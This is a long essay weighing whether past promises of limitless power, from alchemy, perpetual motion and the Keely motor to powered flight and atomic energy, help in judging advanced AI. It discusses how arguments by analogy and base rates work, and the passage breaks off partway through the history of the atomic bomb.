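# Do past promises of unlimited power help us judge the risks of advanced AI?

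## What is being compared with what, and what is the dispute about?

People often appeal to history when they argue about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Alchemists promised gold from base metal, inventors promised engines that would run for ever without fuel, and early promoters of atomic power promised electricity at almost no cost. Some people take this record as a reason to expect that AI will disappoint. Others cite the atom bomb as a reason for fear, and others think AI has too little in common with anything earlier for the record to help. "Advanced AI" here covers today's most capable systems and hypothetical ones, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary, and superintelligence, which would far outdo people at nearly all of them.

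### What AI's developers promise

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made one of the largest promises about AI in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He argued that human progress has long been limited by ideas and the ability to carry them out, and that intelligence and energy will become so plentiful in the 2030s that both limits give way. He wrote that "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". He also said that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within grasp. The phrase "too cheap to meter" dates from the early years of atomic power.

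Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He meant a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. Elon Musk made an even larger claim on 7 November 2026. In an interview with the investor Ron Baron, which the Vietnamese site Soha covered in *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ*, he said superintelligence will more than meet every human need, with a very high income for all and better medical care than anyone can get today.

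The exact wording of these promises matters. heise online's *Altman*, a German press report on the 2025 essay, says he promised unlimited intelligence and energy. Altman wrote "wildly abundant", and he qualified the claim with "theoretically" and a condition about governance. Governments are more cautious still. In the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), officials expect AI to raise productivity and speed up industrial growth, which is the kind of claim people made for electric motors. An argument about promises of unlimited power should therefore identify who made them, because a forecast of higher factory output is not comparable to a claim of perpetual motion.

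The same people also warn about AI's dangers, so the debate does not divide neatly into people who promote AI and people who warn about it. Amodei spent most of his essay on ways powerful AI could go wrong. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, announced that superintelligence is arriving and could become the greatest source of progress in nearly every field. In the same post, he warned that humanity may lose control of it, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.

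### How an argument from analogy works

*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's survey of how analogies for AI influence policy, lists 55 of them, including electricity, nuclear weapons, an alien, a god and a trick. Maas holds that an analogy cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be adequate for figures of speech, but when someone offers an analogy as a reason to believe something, it is an argument and can fail.

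In an argument by analogy, two things are alike in certain known ways and the first has some further feature, so we infer that the second probably has it too. Philosophers call the first the source and the second the target. Suppose your neighbour's kettle broke after eighteen months. Yours is the same model and the same age, so you expect it to break soon. Your neighbour's kettle is the source, yours is the target, model and age are the known likenesses, and breaking early is the projected likeness.

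Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, divided such comparisons into three parts in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). The positive analogy is what the two cases are known to share, here the model and the age. The negative analogy is how they are known to differ, here that your neighbour boils twenty cups a day and you boil three. The neutral analogy is what is true of the source but not yet known to be true or false of the target, and the projected likeness always comes from this part. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes, who introduced them in 1921.

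Bartha sets two requirements for deciding whether the shared features are a reason to worry about your kettle. The first, prior association, is a clear connection in the source case between the known likenesses and the projected one. The second, potential for generalization, is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference in the way. If your neighbour's kettle failed because that model has a weak seal, yours has the same seal and the argument is decent. If your neighbour dropped the kettle, the shared model is no evidence that yours will fail. If the seal wears out only under heavy use, your three cups a day are a disanalogy, a difference that bears on the conclusion, and the argument loses most of its force.

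The requirements matter because the alternative, counting similarities, goes wrong. Bartha gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like those lakes than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the ancient planet was more likely to support life because cold makes life less likely. The additional similarity therefore weakens the argument. Bartha writes that no one has found an acceptable general rule for valid inferences by analogy. The philosopher John Norton thinks no one will, because a particular fact about the cases being compared justifies each inference.

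Hesse, unlike Bartha, wanted the connection in the source to be causal. Bartha's counterexample is Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour and sulphurous smell. The fluid was also attracted by points, so Franklin guessed that lightning would be too, and called for an experiment. He knew of no cause that tied the twelve properties to this attraction, but the strong correlation was enough to make his guess a good one.

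A common argument about AI is that alchemists promised limitless wealth and failed, AI companies promise limitless wealth, and so AI companies will fail. The known similarity is the size of the promise, but that isn't why the alchemists failed. They failed because no chemical process turns one element into another, and an alchemist who promised less would have failed too. A critic could repair the argument in two ways. The first is to show that some law of nature or of computation also stands in AI's way, which takes evidence about AI that alchemy cannot supply. The second is to follow Franklin and claim a correlation, that people who promise everything seldom deliver, whatever the reason. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things resemble each other. By that definition,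 a data centre need not look like a furnace, but the critic has to show a shared pattern, for instance between those who promise, those who pay and the evidence that passes between them.

How strong an analogy must be also depends on how much its user claims. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found this suggestive because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we knew so little about the planets. Both reactions appear in the dispute over AI. A few relevant similarities can support a modest claim like Reid's, such as that AI might prove as dangerous as nuclear weapons and should therefore be investigated. Much stronger evidence is needed to claim that AI will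 probably prove as dangerous, and Mill's objection that we know too little is then much more serious.

### Counting cases instead

We can also use the past without explaining what caused what. We count how often something happened in a set of similar cases, called the reference class, and start from that frequency, called the base rate. If nine of the twenty kettles in your street broke within two years, the base rate is nine in twenty. That is a sensible first guess at the chance that yours will break within two years, before you know anything about its seals.

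It is hard to choose which set to count. If you count only kettles of your model, the figure might be four in five, and you can't work out from the arithmetic which count to use. AI could be classed with other promises of limitless power, most of which came to nothing. It could equally be classed with electricity and the steam engine, which economists call general-purpose technologies because they spread through the whole economy and have many uses. The first class would suggest there is little to worry about, while the second would call for a good deal of preparation. Whether we can learn anything about AI from a long list of failures therefore depends on which cases were put on the list, and why.

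### Promise, capability and danger

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating a technology's promise, capability and danger as one thing. Its promise is what promoters say it will do, its capability is what it can do, and its danger is the harm it can cause. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

A technology can fall short of what was promised and still be dangerous. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt O'Shaughnessy doubted that superintelligence was near. He wrote that the history of machine learning is full of short-lived trends. His doubts about how far the methods of 2023 could go look weaker now, since Amodei reported in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed almost all their coding to AI. But O'Shaughnessy's main point,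 that AI far short of superintelligence can still make disinformation cheaper to produce and widen inequality, does not depend on those doubts. Altman, from the opposite camp, makes a related point when he notes that a small misalignment, a slight mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it, does a lot of damage once hundreds of millions of people use the system.

Great capability does not guarantee great danger either. Amodei, who is as worried as any head of an AI company, grants that AI may advance more slowly than he expects, and separately that it may advance quickly while some or all of the risks he describes never materialise. Different evidence would show whether he was wrong about the pace or about the risks. A system could also do everything its makers claim and leave most people no richer. In Altman's account, abundance also requires good governance, and he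 wants access to superintelligence spread widely once the safety problems are solved.

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that people should ask whether AGI will transform society before asking whether the transformation will help or harm, and that public debate tends to skip the first question. This order is right for the largest dangers, since an AI that cannot outperform people at much is unlikely to take over from them, but not for the harms that O'Shaughnessy lists, which can occur even if AGI does not transform society.

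### Four conclusions from the same history

One argument is that AI will disappoint and is therefore not very dangerous. The economist Daron Acemoglu holds that it will disappoint. According to Fisher and Severini, he looked no more than ten years ahead, expected much smaller effects than most forecasters, and warned against "AI hype", meaning claims that run ahead of the evidence and serve to attract money or support. One of his reasons is that AI trained on human behaviour may learn to copy people without learning to outperform them. This reason concerns the technology and does not depend on the history of alchemy. The conclusion that AI is not very dangerous is the weak part of the argument, because it also requires assuming that only AI that does what its makers promised can do serious harm. O'Shaughnessy, who shares much of the scepticism, rejects that assumption.

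*AI will be dangerous, as earlier powerful technologies were.* António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took this line in June 2023 when he urged governments to heed developers who had ranked the threat from AI with the risk of nuclear war, though ranking two dangers together is not strictly an argument from one to the other. People do rely on the analogy when they borrow a remedy from the earlier technology. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Altman had discussed with his staff three proposals for developing AI safely. According to the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, one of them was an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he seemed to favour it. Such a plan assumes that inspectors can find and count the dangerous part of AI as they can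 with uranium, and Bartha's second requirement applies to that assumption.

*Those who make promises about AI and those who warn about it both have interests that need scrutiny.* James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep the rest of us safe from it. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar criticism of some who warn about AI. He wrote in 2023 that they are company heads who would profit if regulation shut out new competitors. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) openly describes abundance as part of the company's mission and also as part of "the economic engine that drives our business". Such interests don't make a promise or a warning false, and they don't settle how capable or dangerous AI is. They do mean that the word of someone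 who has them should count for less than evidence others can check.

*AI is too new for the past to guide us.* Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that technology was heading for a "singularity", a point past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Altman leans the same way when he says the 2030s are likely to be wildly different from any earlier time. But a few paragraphs later he writes "if history is any guide" and points to the industrial revolution to reassure readers about jobs.

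That slip is hard to avoid, since the case for a break with history usually rests on a historical trend. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output doubled, and he came to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, makes a more careful argument. He grants that each technology speeds up and then levels off in an S-curve, but argues that a steeper curve always follows, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks that the whole is one big S-curve and that we are somewhere in the middle of it. Modis has also misjudged where a curve would level off. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now about 92 per cent.

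Fisher and Severini conclude from quarrels like this one that the dispute over AI's future is fundamentally about history, and that technical knowledge could settle little of it. They overstate this somewhat. Whether a system can write working software is a technical question with an answer. But when people predict how far progress will continue from there, they rely on the past, including those who say that it no longer applies.

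## What did alchemists and inventors of perpetual motion promise, and what became of it?

Alchemy and perpetual motion are the standard examples of limitless promises that came to nothing. Before using them as evidence about anything else, we need to know why clever people believed in ideas that are now easy to laugh at, and when anyone first had good reason to stop believing in them.

### Why transmutation seemed reasonable

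The alchemists' best-known aim was transmutation, turning lead, tin or another base metal into gold. Writings under the name of Jabir ibn Hayyan, the half-legendary founder of alchemy in the Islamic world, describe metals as blends of mercury and sulphur of various kinds, and trace their differences to a balance of four qualities: hot, cold, wet and dry. The philosopher Goodman explains in *Alchemy, Mythology, and Artificial Intelligence* that this theory made the metals interchangeable in principle. If two metals contain the same ingredients in different proportions, someone who can alter the proportions can turn one into the other.

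What people saw in workshops and mines seemed to show that one metal could become another. Iron left in the blue water that drains from copper mines comes out coated with copper. (The copper was already in the water and swaps places with some of the iron.) Copper heated with zinc ore becomes brass, which is yellow like gold. Miners often found silver in lead ore, as if the lead were slowly ripening into silver. Nobody yet knew that gold is an element, so they had no good reason to treat it as different in kind from brass.

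Alchemists expected the philosopher's stone to make gold. They also expected it to heal diseases and prolong life, hopes that the political scientist Farrell (2025) compares with Amodei's hopes for AI in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, wrote in about 1678 that the stone could also call up angels, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, which adds that this belief was not uncommon among alchemists of the time.

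Rulers paid for the search for the philosopher's stone. The most famous patron was Rudolf II, Holy Roman Emperor from 1576 to 1612, who gathered alchemists at his court in Prague. John Dee, an English mathematician and adviser to Elizabeth I, claimed to have turned mercury into gold in front of Rudolf. Dee's companion Edward Kelley stayed on in Prague, won a title and ended up in prison. Farrell writes that Rudolf squandered his realm's money on the stone, but gives no sum. That is a little harsh on the court as a whole, since Rudolf also employed Johannes Kepler, who worked out the shape of the planets' orbits there.

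Some of the people who took patrons' money were thieves. Ben Jonson built his comedy *The Alchemist* (1610) around a gang of them. In 1722 the chemist Étienne-François Geoffroy described the methods of such thieves to the Paris Academy of Sciences. They hid real gold in crucibles with false bottoms and in hollow stirring rods, so a patron could watch lead go into the fire and gold come out.

### What alchemy left to chemistry

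Lawrence Principe and William Newman, two historians of science, have spent much of their careers arguing against older histories that treated alchemy as a superstition chemistry had to overcome. They point out that until about 1700 people used "alchemy" and "chemistry" more or less interchangeably, for a trade that included making medicines, refining metals and trying to make gold. For *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002), they studied the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey, an alchemist who taught the young Boyle. They found that Starkey planned his experiments, checked them against his theory and changed his approach when they failed.

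Newman's *Atoms and Alchemy* (2006) describes a good example of what alchemical work could produce. Daniel Sennert, a German professor of medicine, dissolved silver in acid until the liquid was clear, passed the liquid through paper and then recovered the silver as metal. The silver must have survived in particles too small to see or to catch in the filter. Newman argues that Boyle drew on this experiment in his own case that matter consists of particles. The result is also some evidence against transmutation, since a metal that comes through acid unchanged doesn't behave like a mixture that anyone can easily adjust.

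Alchemy also led to more tangible discoveries. Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in Hamburg in 1669 while looking for the philosopher's stone in large quantities of urine. Johann Friedrich Böttger, whom the ruler of Saxony had locked up to make gold, instead helped work out how to make porcelain, which made money. These cases show that a programme can fail completely at its stated aim and still leave useful knowledge behind. They don't vindicate the promise, and we can't tell what the same people would have discovered with a better theory.

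### The Act against Multipliers

On 13 January 1404 Henry IV of England signed a law that made it a felony to "multiply" gold or silver, or to use "the craft of multiplication". The mathematician John Baez explains in *Puzzle 17* that to multiply gold meant to make more of it, since alchemists thought a substance could multiply under the right conditions.

Henry had taken the throne in 1399 and spent much of his reign fighting off rebellions and plots. According to the Library of Congress (2023), he was wary of anything that could weaken the crown, and alchemists' gold might go into counterfeit coins and debase the currency. The worry was partly sensible, because although nobody could make gold, people could make metal that looked like it. Goodman notes that contemporaries readily confused alchemy with counterfeiting. However, counterfeiting the king's coin had been treason since 1351, so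 the new Act can't have added much protection against fakes. It did add a ban on making real gold, because Parliament took the alchemists' promise at face value and wanted to prevent the consequences of their succeeding.

The crown's attitude soon changed, and in the 1440s Henry VI began to license alchemists. Goodman says he did so to control inflation, while the Library of Congress says he wanted a way around the statute to help pay for his wars. The second account is more convincing, because transmutation was already illegal and a licence could only loosen the ban. If that account is right, Henry VI hoped to raise money from the same promise that his grandfather had feared as a threat to the coinage.

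The Act stayed in force for 285 years. Its repeal received royal assent on 20 August 1689, according to The Grub Street Project's *An Act to repeal the statute made in the fifth year*. Many books give the year as 1688 because of how Parliament then dated its statutes. Isaac Newton credited Boyle with starting the repeal. Baez says Boyle's motive was that he was trying to make gold himself, while EARTH Magazine says he argued that the Act impeded important research.

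The repealing statute, reproduced in British History Online's *An Act to Repeale the Statute made in the fifth yeare*, gives a different reason and hardly mentions alchemy. It states that people had become very skilled at melting and refining metals and at extracting gold and silver from ores, but worked abroad for fear of the old penalty, "to the great Losse and Detriment of this Realme". If that is right, the ban mainly harmed ordinary metallurgy. A suspicious magistrate could mistake a refiner extracting a little silver from lead ore for someone turning lead into silver.

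It is hard to say how much harm the ban did. The preamble gives no number of refiners and names no lost process, and its drafters had an obvious interest in making the old law look bad. The ban doesn't seem to have stopped private experiments, since Boyle was writing about transmutation more than ten years before the repeal. The Act may have deterred some swindlers, but it didn't prevent a flood of artificial gold, because alchemists could not make gold.

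In 1689 Parliament required anyone who extracted gold or silver by the newly legal arts to take it to the royal mint in the Tower of London, which would pay full value for it. The metal could be used only for coin. Lawmakers still wanted to be sure that any new gold would end up with the crown, even after nearly three centuries without a success.

### Wheels that ought to turn

A perpetual motion machine usually means one that powers itself, ideally with some power left over to grind corn or pump water. The standard design is the overbalanced wheel. Verance and Dircks (1916), in *Perpetual Motion*, describe one that the architect Wilars de Honecort sketched in the thirteenth century, with seven heavy mallets hinged to the rim. In later versions, the mallets flop outwards on the descending side and fold inwards on the rising side. A weight far from the axle turns a wheel more strongly than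 one close to it, as on a seesaw, so the descending side should always keep the wheel turning.

John Wilkins, an English clergyman who later became a bishop, designed a wheel of this kind with sixteen weights and was sure it would work. He then tested the idea with a calculation, which he published in 1648. He measured the pull of each weight by its horizontal distance from the axle and found that each side added up to 43. The descending weights hang further out, but at any moment there are fewer of them. Wilkins also planned a water screw that would drive itself, and was close to crying "eureka" over it, but it failed too.

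Wilkins likened perpetual motion to the philosopher's stone, as one of the great secrets that had occupied clever people for ages. He would not call it impossible, and his evidence supported that caution. He had shown why two designs failed, but another might have worked. Inventors kept proposing new ones. American Heritage's *Why Won't They Work* lists wheels that pump their own water, steel squirrels that chase a magnet, and rings of balloons that inflate under water to lift themselves. A thousand such failures ought to make anyone doubt the next attempt, but they don't show that it must fail.

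### The Paris Academy stops reading

By the late eighteenth century, skepticism about perpetual motion had hardened. *Perpetual Movement*, an article in the first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, said that the principles of mechanics gave reason to think such motion impossible. On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, to which inventors all over France turned for a final judgment on scientific questions, voted to stop examining several kinds of submissions, including perpetual motion machines.

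Jacob (2005) recounts in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* that the Academy issued the ban after a valet of the Duke of Orléans sent in his second attempt to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle. His proof defined the square root of a number as one eighth of that number. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on circle squaring since 1686. The minutes of the meeting name only that problem, but Jacob writes that the ban also covered perpetual motion and the trisection of the angle.

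The Academy published its reasons. On circle squaring, it cited partial proofs of impossibility by James Gregory and Newton, and more than seventy years' experience showing that correcting such authors was useless. It also wanted to end a rumour that governments had promised a large reward for the solution, and it claimed that the obsession had ruined families and disturbed public order. Jacob finds this last reason overblown, since fewer than ten of the roughly 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably in defending their work. On perpetual motion, the Academy argued from mechanics that a driving force cannot produce an effect greater than its cause, so a machine has no surplus to renew its own motion.

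The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert led the academicians who wanted the ban, but others disliked it and thought the Academy should go on teaching people where they had gone wrong. The ban also came before Ferdinand Lindemann completed the proof, in 1882, that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass. It did not end the rumour about prizes. In December 1852 Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* complained that many Americans still believed the French Academy and the Royal Society in London were offering great rewards for perpetual motion. An American consul had just written to the Academy to ask about them on behalf of a fellow citizen.

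### Why every such machine must fail

In the 1840s, James Joule, Hermann von Helmholtz and others established the conservation of energy, which gave the full reason why perpetual motion machines could not work. Energy can move from place to place and change form, but the total stays the same.

Take one weight of mass m on Wilkins's wheel. As it falls through a height h it gives up an amount of energy mgh, where g is the strength of gravity, and lifting it back to the top costs exactly mgh. How far out it hangs on the way makes no difference. After one full turn every part of the wheel is back where it started, so the wheel has gained nothing, and friction has taken a little away. The same accounting works for magnets, floats and water screws. For any machine that returns to its starting state, the work it delivers over a cycle can't exceed the energy that enters it:

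W<sub>out</sub> ≤ E<sub>in</sub>

With no fuel, wind or falling water, E<sub>in</sub> is zero, and so is the useful work. An engine that ran only on the warmth of the surrounding air would satisfy this rule, but the second law of thermodynamics makes it impossible, because an engine can't keep turning heat into work without somewhere colder to put part of the heat.

An examiner who knows this no longer has to find the mistake in each design. The argument also covers machines that nobody has drawn yet, however good their bearings are. When a machine does appear to run by itself, the examiner has reason to suspect that power is getting in from somewhere.

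### The Keely Motor Company

John Worrell Keely, a Philadelphia mechanic and former carnival barker, began showing off a new source of power in the early 1870s. He called it "etheric force", after the invisible ether that physicists of the time thought filled all space. According to Museum of Hoaxes' *The Keely Motor Company*, he promised that with a quart of water, his generator would produce enough power to pull a fully loaded train for more than 75 minutes. Backers formed an association in 1873 and incorporated it as the Keely Motor Company a year later, according to the encyclopedia article *Keely Motor*.

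People believed Keely because they watched his machines fire bullets, saw wood and lift weights. The Inangahua Times' *The Keely Motor* reported in June 1877 that the chief engineer of the United States Navy had watched the experiments and was certain that Keely had produced the effects, but could not explain them. The newspaper also repeated a claim that Keely refused to take a cent until he had convinced the whole world.

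Investors funded Keely anyway. Prominent New Yorkers raised $100,000, about $3 million today, to put his motor on the market, according to a January 1899 newspaper report reproduced in Kook Science's *John Worrell Keely*. Keely spent $10,000 of it on his debts and $60,000 on a motor that did not work. Investors kept paying for years afterwards, so the full loss was probably much larger. According to *The Etheric Force Machine*, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, Keely built more than 2,000 machines but never one for sale. In 1888 a court jailed him for contempt when he refused to explain the motor to a committee of experts.

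Keely died in November 1898, and investigators working with the *Philadelphia Press* took up his laboratory floor. *Investigations at the Keely Laboratory*, published in Scientific American in February 1899, reports that they found a hollow steel sphere, 40 inches across and weighing 6,625 pounds, under a trapdoor in a back room that no visitor had been allowed to enter. A former employee said he had helped to test it at enormous pressure. Thick-walled tubes with a very fine bore, the same kind as the "wires" on Keely's machines, ran under the joists and through a brick wall to the exhibition rooms. Keely used to start his demonstrations by playing a violin, a zither or a harmonica, and the investigators guessed that he worked a valve with his foot while he played.

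That last detail is conjecture, and nobody saw the system operating, because the apparatus was gone by the time the floor was taken up. But a pressure vessel in a pit and pipes hidden in the brickwork are hard to explain innocently. Some of his supporters, mostly investors, kept defending him.

*Scientific American* was suspicious of Keely early on. Papers Past's *The Keely Motor Deception*, an article from the magazine that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in September 1875, remarked that its readers had seen all these wonders done before, "on paper". By 1884 the magazine had named compressed air as the likely source of power. Conservation of energy alone could not have disproved his claim, because he said he had found a new store of energy, and the law forbids only getting energy from nothing. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and radioactive atoms turned out to hold such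 a store. Keely's conduct should have warned investors off. For about 25 years he chose the room, the machine and the moment of every demonstration, and kept the workings to himself.

### Powered flight

Believers in perpetual motion reply that scientists have often declared something impossible shortly before somebody did it, an argument Verance and Dircks set out with some sympathy. Their best example is powered flight. Simon Newcomb, the most eminent American astronomer of his day, warned Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution that his flying machines were folly. The physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society in 1896 because he had no faith in any flight except ballooning. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and thirteen years later Verance and Dircks wrote that thousands of flights took place every day.

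Those who doubted heavier-than-air flight had much weaker grounds than the Paris Academy. Verance and Dircks themselves note that Newcomb never claimed a scientific proof against it. He thought that unstable air would keep it a daredevil's stunt. His one quantitative argument, published in 1901, was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine quadruples its wing area but multiplies its weight by eight, so bigger machines are harder to keep in the air. That is correct, and designers still have to deal with it, but it only shows that there is some limit for a given engine and material. It doesn't show that the limit lies below the weight of one passenger, and a lighter engine raises it. Langley's unmanned models had already flown in 1896, and birds showed that no law of nature prevented heavier-than-air flight.

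Alchemy falls somewhere between the two. For most of its history, the case against it rested on repeated failures and frauds. A proper reason emerged only as chemists came to recognise gold as an element, and physicists later explained that an atom is gold because of its nucleus, which chemical reactions don't change. This ruled out making gold in a furnace but not by every means, a limit nobody saw at first. As Goodman points out, people can now change one element into another by acting on the nucleus directly. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported in 2025 that they had turned lead into gold, a few trillionths of a gram at a time.

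A sceptic who argues from the mistakes of today's AI systems, rather than from a law of nature that limits them, is in Newcomb's position. The sceptic may be right, but a better design could prove him wrong within weeks.

The aeroplane is also the only machine here that did what its promoters hoped, and it did by far the most harm. Keely's investors lost their savings, but in 1911, less than eight years after the Wrights' first flight, an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya from an aeroplane.

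| Case | Promise | Reason for belief | Outcome | Harm | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | Gold, cures, long life | Theory that metals share ingredients; misleading workshop results | No chemical process makes gold | Fraud, patrons' losses, a ban that may have driven refiners abroad | Laboratory methods, phosphorus, porcelain |
| Perpetual motion | Power without fuel | Wheels that look unbalanced | Impossible, by conservation of energy | Inventors' money and time | Practice in mechanics |
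| Keely's motor | A train run on a quart of water | Demonstrations that impressed engineers | No product; hidden pipes and pressure vessel | $100,000 from one group of investors, probably much more in all | None of note |
| Powered flight | Travel by air | Birds; Langley's models | Success in 1903 | Crashes, bombing | Better engines, knowledge of airflow |

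## What does atomic energy show about promise and danger?

Atomic energy is the strongest evidence against the idea that an inflated promise is a sign of a small danger. Its early promoters promised about as much as the alchemists had, and most of it never came. But atomic bombs destroyed two cities six years before a reactor produced any electricity.

### Radium and the Garden of Eden

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings without being heated. Newspapers soon claimed that an ounce of radium would drive a fifty-horsepower car around the earth, according to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens's *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of hopes and fears about the atom before the Second World War.

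Frederick Soddy, an English chemist, made the grandest promise about atomic energy. He and the physicist Ernest Rutherford had worked out that radioactive elements turn into other elements. Soddy wanted this transmutation for its energy, rather than for gold as the alchemists had. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), he wrote that people who could transmute matter would hardly need to work for their bread, and could transform deserts, thaw the poles and make the world "one smiling Garden of Eden".

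The promise of atomic energy had a better scientific basis than alchemy. By the early 1920s physicists knew that four hydrogen atoms, at 1.008 units each, weigh 4.032 units, while the helium atom they could form weighs about 4. Einstein's equation E = mc² implies that the missing mass, a little under one per cent, would be released as energy, and the amount is enormous because c, the speed of light, is so large. Francis Aston, who measured the weights, said in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He said that with such stores of energy there would be "literally no limit to the material achievements of the human race".

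The people who made these promises also saw the danger. In 1903, Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might only be waiting for a detonator. Pierre Curie warned in his 1905 Nobel lecture that criminals could do great harm with radium, although he expected it to do more good than evil in the end.

H. G. Wells used both the promise and the danger that Soddy saw in atomic energy in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel he dedicated to Soddy's book. Scientists in the novel learn to release atomic energy in 1933, and in 1956 a world war with atomic bombs wrecks the great cities before a world government takes over. Wells got the mechanism wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for weeks. In April 1914, Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that the idea of releasing atomic energy did not then seem at all promising.

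### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, by then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that talk of power from the atom was "moonshine". In the wording that Badash and colleagues give, he limited this claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, though people usually quote it as a flat dismissal. But he also predicted at the meeting, wrongly, that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent.

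Rutherford had good figures for the methods he knew. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million split an atom. Even at just 20,000 electronvolts each, a hundred million protons need 2 trillion electronvolts, over 100,000 times the energy released by the one split. Ernest Lawrence in California called this "purely a matter of marksmanship" and kept trying. Rutherford was right about this method, and nobody has ever produced useful power with it.

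Other eminent physicists agreed with him. Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, was sure that the Creator had made the world foolproof against such accidents. But in 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that someone need only find a reaction that starts with a neutron and releases more neutrons, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions when he accepted his Nobel Prize in 1935.

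Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. It had always irritated him when experts said something couldn't be done. By his own account, he thought of a way around the problem while crossing Southampton Row, though historians dispute the exact day and how clear the idea was at first. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the reactions would continue without anyone firing more particles.

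Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He filed a patent in 1934 that proposed beryllium, which doesn't work, and relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had detected. He told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office over an earlier scheme. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret for him, and asked it to withdraw the patent because his latest candidate, indium, had also failed. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just split uranium in Berlin. A month later Szilard cabled the Admiralty to ask it to disregard his letter.

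In 1935 a reasonable outsider would have had more reason to believe Rutherford, who argued from measurements, than Szilard, who couldn't name an element that would sustain a chain reaction. Rutherford made a mistake similar to Simon Newcomb's about flight: he had shown that the known methods fail, but no law of nature ruled out the others. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, concludes that a prominent expert's strong dismissal is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because scientists have so often ridiculed an idea shortly before it came true. But scientists also dismissed perpetual motion and were right, so the reason an expert gives is better evidence than the expert's eminence.

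### From fission to the bomb

Uranium turned out to be the element Szilard had been looking for. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the Berlin result as fission, in which a neutron makes a uranium nucleus break into two large pieces. They calculated that each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, whereas an energetic chemical reaction releases only a few electronvolts. By April 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that each split also frees neutrons, about 2.5 on average by modern measurements.

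Some of those neutrons escape or end up in impurities. Let k be the average number per split that go on to split another nucleus. One split then leads to k<sup>n</sup> splits in the nth round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, it runs steadily, as in a reactor. If k is 2, the number of splits per round grows by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup> in 67 rounds, roughly the increase that Ord says a useful release of energy requires. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge of Berlin published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

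After that, physicists disagreed mainly about scale. A bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is slow and expensive. Bohr said making a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. The table compares the early estimates Ord collected with the bomb the Americans dropped on Hiroshima.

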